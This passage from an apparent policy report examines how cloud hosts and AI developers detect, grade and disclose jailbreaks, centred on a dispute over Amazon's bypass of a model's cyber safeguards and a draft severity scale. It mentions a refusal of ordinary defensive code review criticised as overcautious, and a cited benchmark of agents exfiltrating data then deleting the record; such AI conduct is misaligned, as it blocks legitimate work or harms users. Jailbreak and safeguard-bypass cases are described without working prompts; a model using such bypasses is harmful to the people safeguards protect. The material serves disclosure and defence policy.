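The cloud company's name does not always show who holds the data. AWS also sells Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, and Google offers a version of Claude that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor for both. An investigator who learns that a criminal "used Claude on AWS" would need to know which AWS service it was before asking for the records.

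Anthropic's classifiers also check requests as they arrive on every platform. Anthropic operates them on Foundry, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has said who operates them on Bedrock. Developers can't enter the accounts that run their models on Bedrock, so the classifiers presumably run under AWS's control, as part of the software that Anthropic delivers. If so, when Anthropic fixes a classifier, the fix won't protect Bedrock's customers until AWS installs it.

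These arrangements affect who needs to report to whom. If someone on Bedrock uses Claude to plan an extortion campaign, AWS has the evidence, and Anthropic may learn of it only if AWS sends a report. On Foundry, Anthropic is more likely to notice the misuse and may need to tell Microsoft, because the same customer could be misusing other models or services on Azure. An attacker who spreads requests across several platforms may not look suspicious on any of them. AWS can't see the traffic on Google Cloud, and Anthropic may see neither, so the companies might have to compare records to detect the campaign.

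Some large customers' activity is becoming less visible to both companies. In September, Anthropic announced a system in which a customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software still analyses the data, but it sends warnings to the customer and does not require review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 organisations helped to develop the system, including large banks whose rules restrict who may read sensitive material. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

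Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no stored records, which AWS allows until the end of 2026. The real-time classifiers still check their requests, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but nobody can search past requests for a campaign spread over several weeks.

Under the new system, the customer may be the only party with enough evidence to make a report. This is reasonable if, for example, a thief steals a bank's password, because the bank has good reason to investigate. It works less well if the people who receive the warnings are the ones misusing the model. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes, "the alert queue is now yours to staff", so the customer also needs people to read the warnings.

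### Misuse that Microsoft has handled

In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen a group take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. The researchers believed the group might be linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Microsoft notified its partner OpenAI, which could then investigate and block accounts.

The group was suspected of wanting the answers to train a competing model. Such a group doesn't need a jailbreak, because each question can be harmless and only the number of questions is suspicious. Refusal training would therefore do little to stop it. Someone has to monitor the traffic to detect this, and in this case the cloud company apparently noticed the activity.

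In the other case, Microsoft acted mostly alone. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others, who made harmful images. Microsoft revoked the group's access, strengthened its defences and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

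Microsoft could do all this without OpenAI because it ran the service and the stolen credentials belonged to its own customers. OpenAI could still have used the technical details, since the same method of bypassing safeguards might have worked on its own service. If thieves stole credentials for Claude on Foundry today, Microsoft and Anthropic would probably have to work together to establish what had happened, because Microsoft manages the Azure accounts while Anthropic examines the suspicious prompts.

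### What a government can add

Suppose AWS finds that a customer has used Claude to look for weaknesses in a water company's network. AWS can close the account, but it may not know who is behind it or which other water companies the same people have attacked. An intelligence agency may recognise the group from its earlier operations. It can warn the other companies, including ones that have never dealt with AWS, and alert developers whose models the group might try next.

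A report about a jailbreak gives an agency less to work with, because it may not identify an attacker or a target. To find out whether anyone is using the technique, the agency would have to check it against intelligence or ask the companies to search their records. The government reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Information like that could make a modest jailbreak urgent, and Amazon's researchers could hardly have discovered it by testing Fable 5.

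Government testers can help with a repair too. CAISI and the UK's AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the safeguards. But only Anthropic could fix the weaknesses they found.

A government can also compel a company to act, and the Commerce Department did so about a day after Jassy spoke to officials. This was faster than Anthropic's repair but far more disruptive. Every Fable 5 customer lost the model, including those who had never asked it about cybersecurity. The order also interrupted defensive work, because the Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

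Nor did the order repair anything. The technique would still have worked on Fable 5 if officials had simply lifted the controls a week later. Compulsion makes most sense when an attack is under way or a developer refuses to act, and even then the developer has to repair the model before people can safely use it again. (The government's legal powers are the subject of a later section.)

### When anyone can download the model

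The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can train and publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. A host that runs a copy of the model for its customers may be the only party able to change that deployment. It can put a filter in front of the model, replace the model with the safer version or stop offering it.

The host also handles the prompts. When Microsoft serves a model from its catalogue through its own interface, it manages the hosting and processes the prompts and answers itself. If a jailbreak report goes only to the developer, the developer might therefore release an improved version for future users while the host's current customers are left with the old one.

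Yet hosts may monitor open-weight models less closely. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, except for four open-weight ones. Google's extra logging covers OpenAI's leading model families but not its other models. This is partly reasonable, because the open-weight models are less capable and a determined criminal can run them privately. But the host may then have no record of who used a jailbreak, even though it is the only company that could check.

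Several hosts may offer the same open-weight model, and each has to protect its own copy. Whoever finds a jailbreak would have to tell all of them, and some may be small companies that the developer has never heard of. No report can reach people who run the model on their own machines, and an attacker among them can keep using the old version indefinitely. A government switched off Fable 5 with a letter to its developer, but it can't switch off those copies that way.

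### When a jailbreak works on several developers' models

The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC handled in 2025 affected products from up to eight companies. Each developer could fix only its own model. Reporting to just one of them would have left the others' customers exposed, perhaps for months if that developer was slow to pass the report on.

Large hosts are well placed to find out how many models a technique works on. Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all offer both Claude and OpenAI's models, and Google also has its own Gemini models. A researcher at one of these companies who finds a jailbreak in Claude could try it on the others the same day and tell each affected developer. The researcher would still miss models that the company doesn't sell. A government agency or a clearinghouse could contact the developers of those models if it had the technical details.

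The host could also protect its own customers while the developers repaired their models. One filter in front of all the affected models might block the technique, if the host had tested it on each one. This could be valuable when one developer repairs its model within days and another takes months. But the filter would also block some harmless requests, and customers might blame the developer.

A reporter has to establish that the jailbreak itself works on other models, because those models may give the same answers without one. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. But this does not show that Amazon's technique got past anyone else's safeguards, so OpenAI may have had nothing to fix.

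## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and by whom?

Whether Amazon should have taken its finding to the White House depends partly on how serious the finding was. If a host reports a trivial jailbreak to a government, officials may restrict a useful product needlessly, but failing to report a grave one could be worse. For example, an AWS researcher might find a jailbreak that lets anyone use a model to discover unknown security holes in hospital software. If AWS told only the developer, and the developer needed weeks to block the technique, the hospitals would get no warning. CNAS suggests that a government could help likely targets strengthen their defences, but it would first need to know about the jailbreak.

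After the June dispute, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, and published the details in early July. Anthropic called it an early draft and asked for criticism.

### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

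| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work on? | A single vulnerability (scores 0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
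| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (scores 0) | The technique is public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were |

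Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might take great prompting skill to carry out but produce an attack that few professional hackers could devise. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty suspected security holes and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify them.

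If the capability gain is zero, the assessor records CJS-0 and stops. Assessors add the scores, so without this rule a popular prompt that gets a model to recite textbook material could look dangerous from its points for breadth, ease and discoverability, even though it gives an attacker nothing new.

The assessor may raise the level that the sum produces, but not lower it. The assessor may raise it if a single answer is dangerous enough to matter by itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. Other reasons are that the developer will need a long time to block the technique, or that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unresolved findings. An assessor who scores capability gain at zero apparently stops before this step, so capability gain matters more than any other axis.

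*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's published examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gives CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, because the same material appears in ordinary tutorials.

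### The Log4Shell example

In the three versions of Anthropic's most instructive example, a jailbroken model does essentially the same thing, but the severity differs. The model finds Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in Log4j, which a huge number of programs use to keep logs. In two versions, it does so in December 2021, the month the vulnerability became public, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it. The capability gain is therefore large and the jailbreak is severe. In the third version, a present-day model finds it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

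The example also shows why assessors need the power to raise a jailbreak's severity level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, even in 2021. But Log4Shell was then an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, and Anthropic treats finding one as one reason to raise the level.

A CJS level can go out of date because it is based on a comparison with the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that justified an urgent call in June might be minor by December if other models had caught up. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report, expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

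With a moving baseline, the severity score of a Fable 5 jailbreak falls if a rival company sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because the jailbreak then adds little to what attackers can already do. The lower score is a reasonable measure of the extra harm from that one jailbreak, but it is a poor reason to leave the jailbreak unfixed, since every developer could point to the others and none would fix their own.

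### Other ways of measuring severity

CNAS proposed four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic published its first outline. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the model's answers are. Capabilities that are already available rank low on it, much as they do on Anthropic's capability gain. "Universality" resembles breadth but extends beyond cybersecurity, the only subject the CJS scale covers. A jailbreak that also unlocks help with biological weapons would therefore score higher under the CNAS proposal. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, so it combines discoverability with part of ease of weaponization.

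The fourth CNAS axis, "depth", has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question and answer from one that works through a long conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. An attacker who can get only single answers must carry out most of the attack themselves, but a jailbroken agent might do much of it for them. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 says that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents' multi-step tasks within days. An assessor using the CNAS axes would have had to raise the depth rating within those days.

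CNAS wants the response to match the risk and lists options from repairing the flaw to ending public access. But it sets no scores or cut-offs and doesn't say which findings warrant which option, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

Neither proposal gives points for the number of developers affected, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and 40% of the rating depends on how many developers and models the technique affects. If 0DIN tests models from five developers, a jailbreak that works on all five developers' models earns two points more than one that works on a single developer's, before counting the number of models. Counting developers helps in choosing whom to notify, because a moderate jailbreak that works on every developer's models may require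 more notifications than a serious one confined to Fable 5.

The harm also depends on what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in the first may be a disaster in the second. A host or its customer may know more about these connections than the developer does.

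*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading AI agents by the worst action they took. The lowest grade, L0, means the agent did only what its user asked or refused the attacker's instruction. At L6, the agent takes a series of increasingly harmful steps, such as sending data to an outside address and then deleting the record of the transfer. In the paper's tests, the usual count showed no successful attacks against one defence, yet the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope.

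### How serious was the Amazon finding?

Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed public account of the tests. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but with the bypass it repaired the flaws. After several manual steps, the researchers obtained scripts for testing the repairs.

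Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Programmers need a model to find a flaw, fix it and check the repair. She knows the field well, having co-written the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her to give an opinion, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to an excerpt quoted by Willison (2026). She also dislikes strict safeguards in general, and in July she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

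Anthropic tested the finding by giving the same work to other models. It reported that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. It also tested whether eight models (five of its own, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) could reproduce Amazon's one exploit demonstration. All eight did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model.

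Other specialists thought the finding was minor. Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise told the Wall Street Journal that the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to The AI Daily Brief. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter against the export controls that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report.

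Accounts differ on whether Fable 5 produced a real exploit. Anthropic acknowledges one demonstration, and people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept". The AI Daily Brief reported that the researchers had not obtained functional exploit code. These accounts could all be true if the code showed that a flaw was real but would not have worked as an attack on a real system. A script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw, so the same code could look like a defensive test to Moussouris and an exploit to an official.

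The official's reading has some basis in Anthropic's own categories, which place exploit development in the high-risk class. But Anthropic judged that Amazon had reached only the safety margin, which seems fair for a demonstration involving one known vulnerability.

The administration took the bypass much more seriously. David Sacks thought that any way past the safeguards on a cyberweapon was serious, and officials had the NSA's unpublished assessment. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* described a further argument that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Axios reported that officials also dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether eight other models could do the same work.

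The argument about foreign adversaries concerns how easily attackers could find and use the technique, while Anthropic's comparison concerns what they would gain from it. Both sides could be right, since a technique can be easy to use and still give an attacker nothing new. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, pointed out that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help.

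But Anthropic's comparison shows only what Fable 5 did with the code Amazon chose, and an attacker might have obtained more with the same technique. Amazon used known or planted flaws, which could hardly reveal whether Fable 5 would also find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If the technique had worked equally well on much harder code, the finding could have been very serious. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but neither the company nor Moussouris describes a test on harder code.

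The open letter's signatories wrote that models of the Mythos class are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, even a thorough jailbreak of Fable 5 would have added little to the tools attackers already had. But Anthropic can't easily rely on this argument, because it contradicts the company's own assessment of Mythos 5.

Moussouris was partly wrong when she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique almost every time, but it also blocks more harmless requests, which is the weakening she predicted.

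### An illustrative score

The score here is this report's own illustration, and neither Anthropic nor the government has endorsed it. On the public evidence, the capability gain is zero, because the vulnerabilities were known or planted, weaker models could find them, and eight other models could produce the one exploit demonstration. The assessor would therefore stop there and record CJS-0.

Suppose a government assessor disagreed and scored the finding as a small capability gain, perhaps because Fable 5 could do the work faster. Breadth would be modest but above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponization would be moderate, because the model complied readily but the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability would be high, because Amazon found the technique within two days of the launch. The total would still fall well short of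 the highest scores, which Anthropic reserves for critical jailbreaks.

Several facts could change this result:

- A tester uses the technique to find serious vulnerabilities that other models miss. This would raise the capability gain, perhaps to the top score of 4.
- The technique produces working attacks on many kinds of software. Its breadth would then be high, and an attacker would have less work to do.
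- The five or more other companies that contacted officials had found separate jailbreaks that combine with Amazon's. Anthropic's rules would allow an assessor to raise the level.
- Criminals or a foreign intelligence service are already using the technique.

None of the four axes directly measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level is not exhaustive, so an assessor could take an attack into account. The company also promises its fastest response to jailbreaks that are causing severe damage. But two assessors might weigh such evidence quite differently.

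Resilient Cyber warns that software security has already had this problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and organisations long used its base score to decide which to repair first. That score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that also considers exploitation.

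### Secrecy lowers the score

A jailbreak's CJS level depends partly on whom the host tells, because discoverability is one of the scored axes. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if AWS reports it only to Anthropic and both keep it confidential, but it gets the full score if AWS publishes it. If a host waits for a high CJS level before telling the government, the jailbreak might therefore never reach that level, because keeping it confidential holds the score down.

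The Amazon finding shows how quickly discoverability can change. Only a few people knew of the technique on June 11. After the government restricted the models on June 12, Anthropic's outside reviewer became part of a public dispute, and on June 15 Moussouris published a description of the tests. An assessor might have scored discoverability at 0 on June 11 but would have had to give it the full score on June 15.

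The rules also conflict when a technique is both confidential and easy to find. Amazon is a trusted reporter, which points to a score of 0. But its researchers needed at most two days to find the technique, so others could probably have found it too. The higher score is safer in such a case, because confidentiality doesn't stop attackers from finding the technique themselves.

A host could avoid most of the circularity by scoring the first three axes before deciding whom to tell. It could then ask how severe the jailbreak would be if the technique became public next week. A jailbreak that would be critical once published deserves a careful notification plan even while it is secret.

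### Who should do the grading?

The developer can usually grade a jailbreak fastest because it has the model, knows what the safeguards should block and can compare the answers with those of other models. But it also has a strong reason to grade low. Anthropic, for example, published its comparison while defending the safeguards of a product that the government had forced off the market. The rule against lowering a CJS level gives limited protection, because a developer can end the process at the first step by scoring the capability gain at zero. Anthropic did name the eight models it tested, so outsiders could repeat the comparison if they had the code Amazon used.

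Officials may have the opposite bias. They are likely to be blamed if an attack follows a warning they ignored, whereas an unnecessary ban mostly harms the developer's customers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stronger AI rules, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether security concerns drove the decision. Officials may also lack technical evidence. In June they acted about a day after Jassy's call, which was long enough to confirm that a bypass worked but perhaps not to test it on other developers' models. Axios reported doubts about how much cybersecurity expertise the administration still had after several people left the White House.

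A host that sells several companies' models can itself compare a jailbroken model with weaker ones. Amazon's researchers included an Opus model in their tests, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. A report that also explained what weaker models could do might have given officials a better idea of the danger. But hosts have commercial interests too, so the developer and the government would want to check their severity ratings.

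Resilient Cyber argues that an independent standards body should run the scale, because people would doubt a scale run by developers just as they doubt software companies' ratings of their own flaws. It favours OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS and the NSA, so companies and government already work together there. A standards body could maintain the scale but may not have the staff or access to grade an urgent finding overnight.

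AI systems could help judge severity, but they can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, scores from a panel of leading models mostly matched those a program calculated by applying fixed rules to records of agents' actions. But the models had the same weakness in judging cases where an agent took a series of increasingly harmful steps. A panel like this might underrate an attack whose individual steps look harmless.

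No single party has the best evidence on every aspect of severity. The developer can measure how reliably a technique works on its model, an independent laboratory can compare several companies' models, and an intelligence agency may know whether attackers already have the technique. CNAS would make CAISI and the NSA responsible for the assessment and have them reproduce each jailbreak, try variants and test it on other models. For the Amazon finding, the most useful variant would have been to try the same technique on code with flaws that weaker models can't find.

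## How do contracts and commercial interests affect where a host reports?

Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon broke a promise of confidentiality to Anthropic when Andy Jassy told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the agreement under which AWS hosts and sells Claude does not appear to be public. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier, sales agent and competitor, which gave it commercial reasons both to keep the finding quiet and to pass it on.

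### What the contracts say

The public's best chance to read the agreement came on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market, because companies file many of their important contracts with such an application. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits. It lists financing agreements with AWS and Google, a chip lease, office leases and employee share plans, but no agreement to host or resell Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, as US rules allow for confidential details that would not matter to investors.

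Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Under the terms described in the prospectus, it can end the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. If Amazon told officials about a confidential finding, that might conceivably count as a serious breach, but it would depend on terms that Anthropic has not published.

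Public rules give more detail on whether someone may test a model's safeguards at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to draw harmful answers from a model violates developers' usage policies. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith. The programmes that offer this protection often don't cover jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one may be admitting to a breach of the rules.

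A host is probably in a stronger position. Amazon had to watch for abuse of Claude on Bedrock and was a Project Glasswing partner, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic had forbidden Amazon's researchers to test the model. But no public account describes what permission they had, and permission to test a model doesn't necessarily include permission to discuss the results with others.

When reporting evidence of misuse, the host also has to consider its contract with the customer. Customers of the most capable models generally have to agree to have their exchanges stored and reviewed, and Google's terms would let it share the data with the developer.

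A customer's consent allows a host to pass evidence on but doesn't require it to. Any duty to tell the developer would normally be in the contract between the host and the developer. If AWS found an extortion campaign on Bedrock, the public could not check whether AWS had to tell Anthropic, or how soon.

Commercial confidentiality clauses can also complicate disclosure to the authorities. They usually make an exception for information that the law compels a company to hand over, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone compelled Jassy. In one account he raised the finding himself, and in another Amazon was answering a request for feedback. An informal request is not a legal order, so the exception might not have covered the call in either case.

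Amazon may not have needed an exception, because its own researchers discovered the jailbreak. The information was arguably Amazon's to share, unless the contract treats test results as Anthropic's property. There is no public sign that Anthropic accused Amazon of breaking an agreement, but this is only weak evidence that the call was allowed, since Anthropic depends heavily on Amazon and would have had good reason to avoid a quarrel.

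### Where developers accept reports

Outside researchers have no hosting contract with the developer, and a host may not have one with every developer whose model a jailbreak affects. Without a contract, they have to use whatever reporting channel the developer offers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 survey found large differences in these channels between companies and even within Anthropic.

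| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | What the reporter may tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme; anyone may submit | May tell other affected developers, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
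| OpenAI, CBRN risks | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from the vulnerability programme; feedback buttons in the product | No specific terms described |
| Meta | Excluded from any vulnerability programme | No specific terms described |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from the bounty programme; a general safety email address | No specific terms described |

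Anthropic announced the open programme in early July, after Fable 5 had returned to the market. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive security reports. Reporters aren't paid and don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The programme gives honest researchers a way to report, but does little to deter malicious ones, who Anthropic has warned might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid channels.

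Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened its cyber programme because of pressure after the export controls, not because cyber risks are less severe than biological ones, and the timing supports them. A better reason to keep biological findings secret is that a transcript explaining how to make a weapon is dangerous even after the developer has blocked the prompt. That reason applies to the transcript, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to say, a year after the repair, that the jailbreak existed.

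Without proper reporting channels, researchers may get no useful response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the technique that had produced it. They received no acknowledgement and couldn't find out whether anyone had acted.

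Established organisations do somewhat better. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and knows people at others. It has found that developers listen but dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. A company the size of Amazon can presumably reach the right team at Anthropic within hours, but it may have less success with a developer whose models it doesn't sell. If Amazon's researchers found that a jailbreak of Claude also worked on Gemini, they might have to rely on personal contacts at Google, a direct competitor.

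### How a confidentiality agreement can block a warning

Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's CBRN programme finds and submits a prompt that gets Claude to give dangerous help with a pathogen, and the same prompt works on two rival models. The researcher needs Anthropic's express consent to discuss the finding outside the programme, so the rival models may stay exposed while Anthropic fixes Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position on warning rival developers ambiguous because the agreements don't clearly permit it, so a cautious researcher would probably keep quiet.

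The researcher can't safely tell a government either. If health officials asked how often people had obtained this kind of help from AI models, anyone who had signed such an agreement would need the developer's consent to answer. The restriction continues after the jailbreak is fixed, so officials may never learn that it existed.

These agreements bind the researcher but do not stop the developer from passing the finding on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information. Anthropic could warn the other two under that agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge the members to use it more and publish how much they use it, but for now a researcher has to trust the developer to warn its competitors.

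A strict confidentiality agreement may encourage people to bypass the developer. Someone who thinks officials should know about a jailbreak can tell them before joining a programme, but may not be free to do so afterwards. Others publish their jailbreaks on X, where attackers can read them before anyone fixes the problem. When OpenAI ran a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their submissions.

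Developers do have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a researcher who publishes too early can help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, which seems reasonable because neither group needs the finding to be public to act on it.

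A host's contract with a developer could include the same exceptions, and a large host has the bargaining power to ask for them. The contract could also require the host to tell the developer whenever it reports a vulnerability to a government. The developer would then get the details from the host rather than from officials, who might give only a vague description, as Anthropic says happened in June.

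### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 and the other $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake at $74.2 billion, based on a February valuation of Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic's valuation had risen to $965 billion by early June.

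These sums gave Amazon a strong reason to avoid alarming the government. Even at the February valuation, a 1% fall in the holding's value would have cost Amazon more than $700 million on paper. An investor with so much at stake would normally want the developer to learn of a flaw first and repair it quietly. It would still want a prompt repair, because a major attack carried out with Claude could reduce Anthropic's value much more than a rumour about a jailbreak.

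Amazon's stake gave it little formal power to demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that Amazon's and Google's shares would generally carry no votes. If Anthropic had refused, Amazon could have complained as an investor but could not have outvoted the founders.

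Amazon also earns money by selling Claude. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. According to 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google together kept about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in during 2025, or $351 million. At the same rate, cloud companies would have earned about $1.25 billion from Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026.

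A host that sells Claude loses some income when a government takes the model away. AWS's loss is limited because it also sells other models. For example, an insurance company that can't use Fable 5 may switch to an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's without leaving Bedrock. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon for computing power don't depend on use, so they would continue as long as Anthropic could afford them.

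Competition, however, could give Amazon a reason to report flaws in Claude to a government. Anthropic named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors in its prospectus. Amazon develops its own models and sells OpenAI's, so it could gain customers for both if officials restricted Claude. A host in this position could exaggerate a minor jailbreak in a report to a government just as a rival model went on sale.

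Amazon's motive as a competitor looks weaker than its motive as an investor, because it would have needed to win a great deal of business from Claude to offset even a small fall in the value of its stake in Anthropic. But a host that sells its own models and owns no part of the developer could benefit from the developer's trouble without sharing the loss.

Amazon is also a government contractor. Its spokesperson told the technology news site GeekWire that it serves many public sector customers and that governments often ask it about security risks. A company in this position may want to help officials who could give it more business. It may also fear being blamed for saying nothing. If criminals had used the jailbreak to attack a federal agency that stored its data on AWS, Amazon would have had to explain why it had told only Anthropic. Both motives favour telling the government early, and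 the fear of an attack is also a legitimate reason to do so.

Finally, Amazon uses Anthropic's models to protect its own software. Herrera and Nolan note that it was one of the first companies in Project Glasswing. The export controls that Amazon's call helped bring about interrupted the partners' use of Mythos 5 and may have slowed Amazon's own defensive work.

Google has a similar mix of interests, although its own models compete more directly with Claude. EconoTimes put Google's expected stake in Anthropic at 13.7%, slightly below Amazon's. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic had committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all suffer if Anthropic failed, but each also sells models that compete with Claude.

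### What is known about Amazon's motives

The public record contains two explanations from Amazon or people close to it: that governments often ask for the company's advice, and that Jassy was worried about all the leading models. Both deserve some caution because of their source, but no public evidence contradicts them.

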